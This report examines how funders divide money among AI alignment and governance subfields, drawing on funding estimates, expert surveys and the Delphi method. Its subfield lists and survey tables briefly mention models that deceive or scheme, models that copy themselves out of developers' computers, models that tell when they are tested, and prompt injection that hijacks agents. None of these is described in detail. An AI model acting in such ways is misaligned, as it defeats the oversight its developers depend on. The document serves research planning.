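# How to set priorities across the subfields of AI alignment and AI governance

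## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check every step. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements under which people build and use those systems. Each field contains many subfields with their own methods and specialists. Setting priorities means deciding how much money and how many people each subfield gets.

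A funder with a fixed sum, say $100 million, cannot give every subfield all it could use. The subfields address different harms. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon address misuse by people, while research on models that deceive their operators addresses loss of control of the models. Subfields also mature at different speeds. A good team can build a new test in months, but a mathematical theory of safe training may take a decade, and by then companies may already have deployed the systems it was meant for. The choice therefore depends partly on a forecast of how fast AI will advance, which nobody can make with confidence. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, hedges against this uncertainty. Most of its AI teams work by theme, but one plans only for the case in which transformative AI, meaning AI that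 radically changes society, arrives within a few years, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

### The subfields

On the technical side, the lines of work that recur in most funders' plans are these:

- Interpretability researchers study the internal computation of a neural network to find out why it produces a given answer.
- Work on scalable oversight looks for ways in which people can judge output that they could not check unaided, for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.
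- AI control starts from the assumption that a model may be working against its operators, and designs monitoring and restrictions that still let them get useful work out of it.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can assist with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale deception.
- Iterative alignment is the everyday shaping of a model's behaviour through further training, which most AI companies do before they release a product.
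- Unlearning removes particular knowledge, such as dangerous virology, from a model that has already acquired it.
- Model security protects a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft and tampering.
- Alignment theory uses mathematics, learning theory and economics to ask which training methods could be safe in principle.
- Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when many AI systems interact.

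A call for proposals from Coefficient Giving named six governance topics, according to the grant-search site Granted AI. The first was technical AI governance, which includes evaluations, standards and compute governance (controlling AI through the supply of advanced chips and data centres). The others were government policy on AI, the internal safety policies of leading companies, international cooperation, law on accountability and liability, and strategic analysis of how AI could cause harm. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes all such policy research from policy advocacy, which involves drafting bills and persuading legislators to pass them.

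The borders between subfields are a matter of convention. Evaluations appear on both lists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) leaves out misuse, policy and general capability evaluations, while the 2025 expert survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) covers 105 technical sub-areas and no governance. Two funders who report the same percentage for "evaluations" may therefore be counting different work.

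### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and the next dollar

Most discussion of priorities uses three criteria. Importance is how much harm solving a subfield's main problems would avert. Tractability is how much progress a given sum of money would buy in a given time. Neglectedness is how little money and work the subfield already receives. Coefficient Giving uses versions of all three to choose whole causes, such as AI safety or farm animal welfare, according to the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving*. A funder that has chosen AI safety still has to divide its AI safety money among the subfields.

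The definitions need numbers before anyone can apply them consistently. In the IAPS report *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tied importance to a reduced risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. They tied tractability to what an additional $10 million or so would achieve over two years. Different thresholds would favour different subfields. They note that a two-year horizon counts against any research that needs five years.

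What a funder wants to know in the end is marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do in a subfield, as opposed to the good that the average dollar has done there so far. In principle it follows from the first two criteria:

harm averted by the next grant = harm averted if the problem were solved × share of the problem that the grant solves

Suppose that solving the problems of one hypothetical subfield would avert 100 units of harm, and solving those of another would avert 40. Funders already spend $200 million a year on the first and $5 million on the second. In both, each doubling of yearly spending solves another 5% of the problem. An extra $5 million raises spending in the first subfield by 2.5%, about 0.036 of a doubling, and averts roughly 0.18 units of harm. In the second, it doubles spending and averts 2 units, about eleven times as much, even though solving that subfield's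 problems completely would avert less than half as much harm.

Neglectedness is not a term in the formula, but it is a clue to the last term, because the first teams in a subfield usually take the best opportunities and later money buys less. Funders would not need this clue if they knew exactly what the next million would achieve. Since they do not, they look at who else is funding the subfield. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, used this reasoning when he told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation does not spend more on the health of American democracy because the problem is "not as neglected" as others.

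A lack of work in an area can be a misleading clue to where money would help. Some areas are empty because money would achieve little there, or because nobody is available to do the work. Others need a large sum before they yield anything. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated eight sub-areas as highly important but not tractable at $10 million over two years. These included supply-chain integrity, confidential computing (processing data inside protected hardware) and attempts to get a model to reveal what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these sub-areas need larger programmes running over several years. If that is right, they might be the best option for a funder with $500 million, though one with $10 million should pass them over.

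Neglectedness weighed heavily in Dickens' review. He chose policy advocacy over technical research mainly because advocacy gets far less money. He chose it over policy research for the same reason, and also because research is most useful when there is plenty of time left, which he thinks there probably is not. The argument is reasonable, but its central premise is weakly supported, since Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into each area.

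Marginal value also changes as funding grows. A funder's "bar" is the lowest return at which it will still make a grant, so it is a rough public measure of what the funder's last dollar achieves. According to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered its bar in 2026 from eight times its benchmark to six, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000. A ranking of subfields made before a large rise in funding may be wrong afterward, even if the science hasn't changed.

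### Who pays, and how much

Funding for AI safety grew fast in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a volunteer's digest from mid-2026, compares the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

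| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | How it finds work to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mostly its own research, some applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Recommends grants to large donors and runs its own funds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Chooses areas itself |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
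| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Rounds of applications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Calls aimed at academic researchers |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Rounds of applications, up to four a year |

By these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the philanthropic total in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. The table's $400 million differs from Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million because the digest adds up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, which don't match the categories Coefficient Giving uses. Since Coefficient Giving is the best-documented funder in the field, the $49 million gap suggests that the other rows may be at least as unreliable.

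The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could in time outspend everyone else on the list. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the stake's value. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion in commitments, in the eight months to December 2026, and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it. The $1 billion covers all its causes, including medical research. In June, the foundation was finalising a little over $130 million in grants for AI resilience, the programme that contains its safety work.

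Governments spend less, at least through open grant programmes. The best documented is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By early 2026 it had £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Only part of this is public money. The backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, but also Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, which alone put in £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is roughly four times as large as the entire programme.

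AI companies fund safety work mostly by employing people to do it. In Arb Research's comparison of five large companies in 2025, the safety team made up less than 5% of staff in the highest case and less than 1% in the lowest. These figures leave out the teams' computing power, which may cost more than their salaries. Some companies also announce large outside programmes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a commitment of AI tools, training and technical help for the operators of critical services. The commitment's stated value matches a year of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, but help in using a company's products is hard to compare with research money.

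Far more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026) put that wealth at about $3.7 billion each in January 2026, making the pledge worth around $20 billion. Berger, using another analyst's model, told Smith that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. Alina Maria Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

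### How funders pick topics

At Coefficient Giving, the choice depends mainly on the judgement of individual grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of its staff, describes three routes to a grant. Some grants begin as outside proposals, which the grantmaker often reshapes. Others renew and increase support for organisations that have done well. For the rest, staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help set up an organisation to fill it. As powerful AI came to seem closer, staff shifted effort towards this third route because they were not getting good applications for many of the gaps they saw. They closed a call for proposals to free up time for this work.

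Coefficient Giving makes grant decisions quickly. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving reports that twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hiring a specialist in one subfield is therefore itself a large allocation to that subfield.

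It also means that a subfield can go without money even though nobody has judged it unworthy. In the comments under the post, a reader who has served as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could each, in his view, put another $10 million to good use, and asked why they were still short of money. The reply gave several reasons, including that some organisations want a wider mix of donors and that some could use the money well, but not above Coefficient Giving's bar "on the current margin". Others were waiting because the staff had no time to look at them. The first two reasons are judgements about where money should come from or what it would buy, while the third is only a shortage of staff time, but to an outsider all three look as if experts had passed over the subfield.

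A second post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, goes further, saying that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project behind them. Its examples include better model specifications (the documents that set out how a model should behave), information security for AI developers, and policy work in countries that funders have neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to fill such gaps with a public call for founders and bounties for successful referrals. These subfields are short of people, so budgeting more money for them would not help until someone is there to spend it.

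The OpenAI Foundation started from a list of harms. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba names four areas for its resilience programme: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He says the foundation chose them because they combine large near-term risks with the chance of immediate impact. It then considers neglectedness within cybersecurity, where it intends to concentrate its money on organisations that cannot afford their own defences. He does not explain how the foundation compared the four areas with each other or with those it left out. The programme overlaps with Coefficient Giving's. Berger says the two organisations compare notes, which seems to be the extent of the coordination between the two richest funders in the field.

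Calls for proposals leave more of the choice to applicants, within limits that the funder sets. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on models with downloadable weights. It suggests directions under three headings and invites other ideas. Some calls reflect a different view of which harms matter. Humanity AI (2026), a funding initiative, has a $10 million open call for community-led projects on education, work and culture, and catastrophic risk is not among its core issues.

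The UK's Alignment Project has the most formal procedure of these. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Those applicants then worked with staff on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants. The procedure compares projects carefully, but the most consequential choice, to fund alignment research rather than, say, model security or international agreements, was made before anyone applied.

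Inside AI companies, safety teams choose much of their own work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* describes a division of labour in which companies do the research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers explore a wider range of ideas. Commercial need also affects what gets worked on. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which every saleable model requires, compared with 10 to 50 on unlearning. Research results can also change a team's priorities within its own subfield. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's activity into readable parts, after it did badly on practical tasks.

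### Which figures are missing

Comparing marginal value across subfields requires knowing how much each one receives now, and that figure is the hardest to find. Coefficient Giving gives no breakdown of its $1 billion by subfield. It names individual grants, such as Resolution's and a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, but we can infer little about the rest from a few large grants. The foundation gives no breakdown of its $130 million across its four areas either. How much money the companies spend on safety is unknown, as is the total of unpublished grants. The Anthropic founders' pledge has no public timetable or list of subfields.

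Only a few rough estimates exist in place of these figures. Rethink Priorities' summary of Dickens' review puts spending on advocacy and implementation at less than a tenth of spending on research, and calls this a quick estimate. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe, who counted LinkedIn profiles and found about three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Arb Research's staff numbers for technical subfields come from a review that spent about two hours on each entry. These estimates are good enough to show that some subfields are many times larger than others, but not to settle whether the next $10 million should go to control or to compute governance.

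### Four ways to choose

No one can look up the marginal value of a subfield, so any method has to rely on judgement, data about harm, or both. In a one-off survey, such as the IAPS survey, experts rate subfields once, without seeing each other's answers. In the Delphi method, experts rate anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, is the scoring procedure that global health researchers use most. Experts propose research options and score each one against fixed criteria, and the options are ranked by average score. Burden weighting allocates money in proportion to the damage a problem causes, or to the damage that research could prevent. All four methods have to deal with experts who favour their own fields, people who copy one another's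 judgements, and areas that go unrated because too few of the raters know them.

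## What do one-off surveys of safety experts show?

The most detailed one-off survey of technical safety research is one O'Brien and colleagues ran for IAPS between December 2024 and March 2025. They used published overviews of the field to divide the research into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas, then went through the list with about 15 experts. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had been first author on a paper that exemplified a sub-area, and 53 (about 10%) responded. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the sub-areas they knew within them. They made 546 assessments in total, an average of about five per sub-area.

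The respondents were a fairly narrow group. Of the 43 who described their background, about half were academics and 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise. Only 7% gave public policy or governance, and one person worked for a government.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that resolving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI (the 100 deaths or $10 billion mentioned earlier). The tractability statement was that "an additional targeted investment" of about $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the mean importance by the mean tractability to favour areas that did well on both,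 giving a promise score that can run from 1 to 25.

### What the experts favoured

The five sub-areas with the highest promise scores were these:

| Rank | Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
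| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 sub-areas as involving evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Research on interactions between AI systems also ranked highly, with every sub-area in that category in the top 30.

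Theoretical research ranked low. The study of how training algorithms search for good solutions came last among the 76 sub-areas with enough ratings to rank, with a promise score of 4.67. Theory aimed directly at safety ranked somewhat higher, but still in the lower half. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property, was 54th, and embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, was 59th.

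Within interpretability, checking whether the methods work ranked 13th, while tracing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th. A funder with a single budget line for "interpretability" would miss this difference.

The sub-areas that respondents thought important but not tractable were mostly in security. The widest gap was in access control and interface hardening (limiting who and what can reach a model), which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 and 2.75.

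Respondents agreed most about detecting latent capabilities, which are abilities a model has but does not show in tests. Sixteen people rated this sub-area, more than any other, and the variance of their ratings was only 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. They disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which are AI systems designed so that someone can prove they are safe. Twelve people rated that sub-area, and their importance ratings had a mean of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. At least one person must have given it a 1 and several a 5 to produce those figures, so the mean summarizes their views poorly.

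All five sub-areas with the strongest agreement are also in the top 15. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these sub-areas have clearer goals than the others. That may be true, but the limits of the rating scale also explain part of the pattern. On a scale that stops at 5, a mean of 4.67 limits the variance to about 1.2, whereas a mean of 3 allows a variance of about 4.

### How firm is the ranking?

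The published variances are enough to work out a margin of error for some of the scores. If I is mean importance, T is mean tractability and n is the number of raters, the standard error of the promise score is roughly:

√[(T² × variance of importance + I² × variance of tractability) ÷ n]

For the oversight and monitoring of agents, the means are 4.67 and 4.22, the variances are 0.50 and 0.44, and n is 9:

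√[(4.22² × 0.50 + 4.67² × 0.44) ÷ 9] ≈ 1.4

The score of 19.7 therefore has a 95% range of about 16.9 to 22.5. Every score from 1st to 16th place falls inside it.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the two means are independent, that the score is normally distributed, and that the nine raters are a random sample of the relevant experts. All three assumptions probably make the range too narrow. People who are enthusiastic about a sub-area may well rate it highly on both questions, and if the two ratings were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 2.0. The t-distribution, which suits small samples better, widens the range to about 16.4 to 23.0, which includes 18th place. The raters also chose themselves, and no formula can correct for that.

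Many of the other scores are less well measured. Four of the top five sub-areas have only three or four ratings for importance, and 37 of the 76 ranked sub-areas have five or fewer. The formula gives no useful estimate of uncertainty for the top-ranked sub-area, because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5, which makes the variance zero. At least one of the four people who rated its tractability didn't rate its importance. If that person had answered "neutral", the promise score would have been 19.1 and the sub-area would have tied for fourth.

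Small groups of raters also tend to produce extreme averages, and the table fits that pattern. Eight sub-areas have only three importance ratings each. Three of these sub-areas ranked in the top 12 and the other five in the bottom nine. Four of those five make up the whole category on the general theory of deep learning, so the same three people may have rated all four. The low rank of safety theory is better supported. Ten to twelve people rated each of its six sub-areas, and no sub-area ranked higher than 45th.

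The survey does separate the highest-ranked areas from the lowest. Causal incentives, a theoretical approach to designing what an AI system is motivated to do, ranked 71st with a score of 8.4 and a 95% range of about 4.9 to 11.9, well below the range for monitoring agents. But the range for verifiable architectures, about 8.2 to 17.9, includes the scores of every area ranked from 11th to 71st. A funder can reasonably conclude that these respondents preferred monitoring agents to causal incentives, but not that they preferred testing for weapons knowledge to testing for cyberattack ability.

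The published top 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they listed only sub-areas averaging at least 4 on both ratings, but the 11th and 12th entries have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Under that rule, communication protocols, ranked 16th, and pluralistic value alignment (aligning AI with the values of many different people), ranked 19th, would replace them. The 12th entry, on how language models reason, also appears in the table of sub-areas that are more important than they are tractable.

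### How the wording affects the ranking

Even with thousands of respondents, the ranking would depend on the questions. One way to see this is to rank the same sub-areas by importance alone:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by importance | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3 (tied) | 44 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 (tied) | 41 |
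| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 (tied) | 23 |
| Weight security | 4.50 | 3.25 | 11 (tied) | 31 |
| Evaluation methodology | 4.14 | 4.20 | 23 (tied) | 14 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 30 (tied) | 15 |

Access control drops about 40 places because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. If the question had specified $200 million and six years, they might have ranked it near the top. The word "measurable" probably affected the rankings too, because a new test is almost by definition a measurable result after two years, while progress on a theory is hard to measure.

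A short horizon does not fully explain why theory ranked low. The study of double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as it grows, scored 3.33 for tractability, the same as verifiable architectures. It came 74th because its importance score was only 2.00. The wording of the importance question may explain that score. Respondents had to judge whether solving a sub-area's problems would itself reduce the risk of severe harm, and a theory of deep learning would do so mostly by helping people in other subfields.

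Another drawback is that the threshold for severe harm does not distinguish an accident that kills 200 people from a catastrophe that kills billions. A respondent could therefore give a 5, for "strongly agree", to both a sub-area concerned with the first and one concerned with the second. Respondents also had no budget to divide, so they could rate one sub-area as important without rating another as less important. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong signal for funders. This result is unsurprising, since each respondent rated about ten sub-areas that they had chosen themselves.

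The survey had no question about neglectedness. The word "additional" in the tractability question may have prompted respondents to think about the next $10 million, but we can't tell whether they knew how much a sub-area already received. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call dangerous-capability evaluations "undercapitalized". Their survey evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that lack of money for top talent was the main bottleneck, which is weak support for a claim about where additional funding should go.

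Counting publications is another way to look for neglected topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4% of the papers it reviewed from AI companies, and 6% of those from universities, dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use. But companies don't publish all their work, and the number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of its funding.

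O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They had hoped for more respondents, and they ask readers to treat the results as directional and as "one piece of evidence among many". They defend their definitions as a way to help funders make near-term decisions. They also note that new reasoning models had changed the field by the time they published, and that respondents proposed 16 research directions missing from the list. For future surveys, they suggest paying respondents, asking for their reasons and updating the results continuously.

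These are sensible replies. The defence of the definitions works for a funder with about $10 million to spend over two years, but less well for one the size of Coefficient Giving.

### Priorities without a ranking

Another way to consult experts is to have them agree on a document. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss a draft that a committee of eight researchers had prepared. After several rounds of comments, the draft became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), whose writing coordinators included Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper. The document divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It does not score or rank the priorities.

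A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, added a fourth part on societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They singled out three needs as critical in light of the past year:

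- preventing and withstanding misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery
- making models with downloadable weights safer
- testing and controlling models that can tell when someone is testing them

They also grouped about 35 research directions under seven policy headings, such as cyber misuse and child safety. This list is more selective than the 2025 edition, but it doesn't help a funder who can afford only four of the directions decide which four to choose.

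Some of the 2026 priorities ranked low in the IAPS survey. One is removing dangerous knowledge from open models so that nobody can easily train it back in. The closest IAPS sub-area, which covers unlearning and other targeted changes to a model's behaviour, came 67th. Another is defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent. The sub-area that includes it came 51st. Open models and agents both advanced a great deal between the two exercises, so the 2026 experts may have been responding to a different situation. It is also easier to get onto a list than to rank highly, because adding one item to a list does not push another down.

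A consensus document has some advantages over a survey. Far more people contributed to each Singapore edition than answered the IAPS survey, and they could explain their views and correct one another's mistakes. They also included staff of AI companies and government bodies, whose agreement may help to get work started. But each edition was meant to record broad agreement, so it would not show a split like the one over verifiable architectures, where some experts saw great promise and others saw almost none.

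### Governance surveys

Both IAPS and the Singapore drafters left out policy research. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is the nearest governance counterpart to the IAPS survey, though it is older. In late 2022, the surveyors contacted 229 people they considered knowledgeable and received 107 responses, a much higher response rate than IAPS got. They asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. This is close to the question a funder faces, but the answers predate GPT-4 and most of today's AI law.

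The best-known governance survey covered company practices instead of research. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts and received 51 responses, about half of them from people who worked at AI companies. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated their agreement, from −2 to 2, with 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do.

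The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed with almost every proposed practice. The average score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Risk assessment before release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9 each. Even the least popular practice, notifying competitors before releasing a powerful model, scored 0.4. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, because experts who support outside audits in general may disagree about who should carry them out and what should happen if a model fails. They reasonably regard the result as a useful starting point for more detailed standards, but it does little to help someone choose among the practices.

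Their results also show how an item's wording can lower its ranking. Respondents rated two similarly phrased statements that companies should follow recognised frameworks, one for security and one for "enterprise risk management". The security statement scored 1.5. The risk management statement scored 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to it, the highest share for any item. Schuett and colleagues concluded that they should have explained the term better, so the lower score may partly reflect how well respondents understood it.

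O'Brien and colleagues cite this survey as support for their finding that evaluations are among the most promising research areas. The two results are compatible but answer different questions. Nearly everyone can agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities without believing that research on such tests needs another $10 million.

More recent work does not fill the gap. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a panel that rated priorities for European AI governance. The panel put transparent, fair and trustworthy AI first, followed by safety evaluations of advanced models, regulation of computing power and antitrust policy. Citizen participation came last, even though several panellists stressed its importance in their written answers. The published percentages and totals imply that only about 19 people gave ratings. They also rated aims for government policy,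 which a government can pursue without new research.

Other recent surveys and lists are further from a ranking of research. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* is a list from its policy committee. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts about AI's future and reported worries such as regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of risks but did not consider how easily anyone could reduce them.

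### Technical and governance work on one scale

No study appears to rank the whole of technical and governance work together. The closest is a study of AI security by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, which compares government policies with engineering projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts of any substantial size. The results went into a formula:

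cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Dividing a problem's value by the number of existing efforts plus one is a simple way to include neglectedness. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. This is crude, since it treats a small team and a large laboratory as equals, but it accounts for neglectedness, which IAPS left out.

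Ranking the projects by cost-effectiveness instead of importance changes the order almost completely. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first for importance, and confidential computing came fourth. An online collection of security guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. By the published scores, only one project, a set of protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems, made the top ten on both measures.

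This happens because the divisor varies far more than the importance score. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, but the divisor is roughly 2,000 for confidential computing and about 4 for the collection of guidance. A cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mainly reflects how easy and uncrowded the projects are. A funder who followed it would fund many easy, modestly useful projects and not confidential computing. The IAPS respondents, a largely different group of experts, also thought confidential computing important but hard, so the two surveys together make that judgement more credible than either does alone.

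Gekker and colleagues also converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the workshop participants. If ten people rate a project 4, its mean score is 10. If three of them rate it 5 instead, the mean rises to 37. On the IAPS scale, the same change would raise the mean only from 4.0 to 4.3. The wider scale may be closer to what experts mean when they call one project far more important than another, but it gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence.

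It also makes the scores less certain. The deterrence strategy scored 46.9 with a standard deviation of 47.6. With at most 14 raters, its standard error is at least 12.7, and the rough 95% range of 22 to 72 includes the scores of every other project in the top ten. Three authors also have a stake in the results because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks). Protocols for audits and specifications for red-teaming came second and third for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclose this conflict, and RAND, the research organisation that co-led the study, had independent reviewers check the scoring for bias.

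## What does the Delphi method add?

The IAPS respondents split over verifiable architectures, and the survey offers no way to find out why. Those who rated the area's importance 1 may have known of an obstacle that those who rated it 5 had missed, or the two groups may have had different systems in mind. A Delphi study's repeated rounds give experts a chance to find out which.

### The procedure and its origin

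A typical study runs like this:

1. The organisers recruit a panel and send every member the same questionnaire. Members answer privately, and nobody else on the panel learns who gave which answer.
2. The organisers summarise the answers, often as a median and an interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), and send everyone the summary.
3. Members answer again, keeping or changing their first answers. Those who are still far from the median explain why.
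4. The organisers circulate these reasons without names, collect counterarguments and ask for another round of answers.
5. They stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers have more or less stopped changing.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the early 1950s at RAND, which then did much of its research for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest. Nobody has been able to check whether the answers also became more accurate.

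The Delphi method was meant to correct the faults of committees, three of which Dalkey (1967) named in *Delphi*. First, the person who talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not that person knows most. Anonymity is supposed to address this. Second, a lot of the talk is irrelevant or repetitive, which controlled feedback is supposed to reduce. Third, groups press their members to compromise. The organisers therefore report a statistic such as the median instead of asking for a unanimous view, so a dissenter's answer still counts at the end. Dalkey expected some disagreement to remain after the final round.

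The Delphi method may still produce some of the conformity it is meant to reduce. A panellist who sees the group's median may move toward it without having learned anything about the question.

### Does it improve accuracy, or only agreement?

To tell the two apart, researchers need questions with known answers. In 1968, RAND put almanac questions to groups of students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. One question was how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students gave an estimate, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, compared the first and second medians on 220 questions:

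| Second median compared with the first | Questions |
|---|---|
| More accurate | 89 |
| Unchanged | 80 |
| Less accurate | 51 |

When the group's answer changed, it improved 64% of the time. None of the eleven groups had more answers worsen than improve. The improvement was modest, however, and much smaller than the growth in agreement.

Dalkey explained the improvement by noting that the students who kept their first answers had, on average, been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the right answer is 100, and half of a group says 110 while the other half says 200. The average is 155. If the first half keeps its answer and the second half moves to 155, the average falls to 132.5, which is closer to the truth. But if the right answer had been 200, the same change would have moved the average further from it. Delphi therefore helps if the people who keep their answers know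 more than the people who change them. They did in these experiments, but a panel on AI could include people who keep their answers because they are stubborn or have built a career on them.

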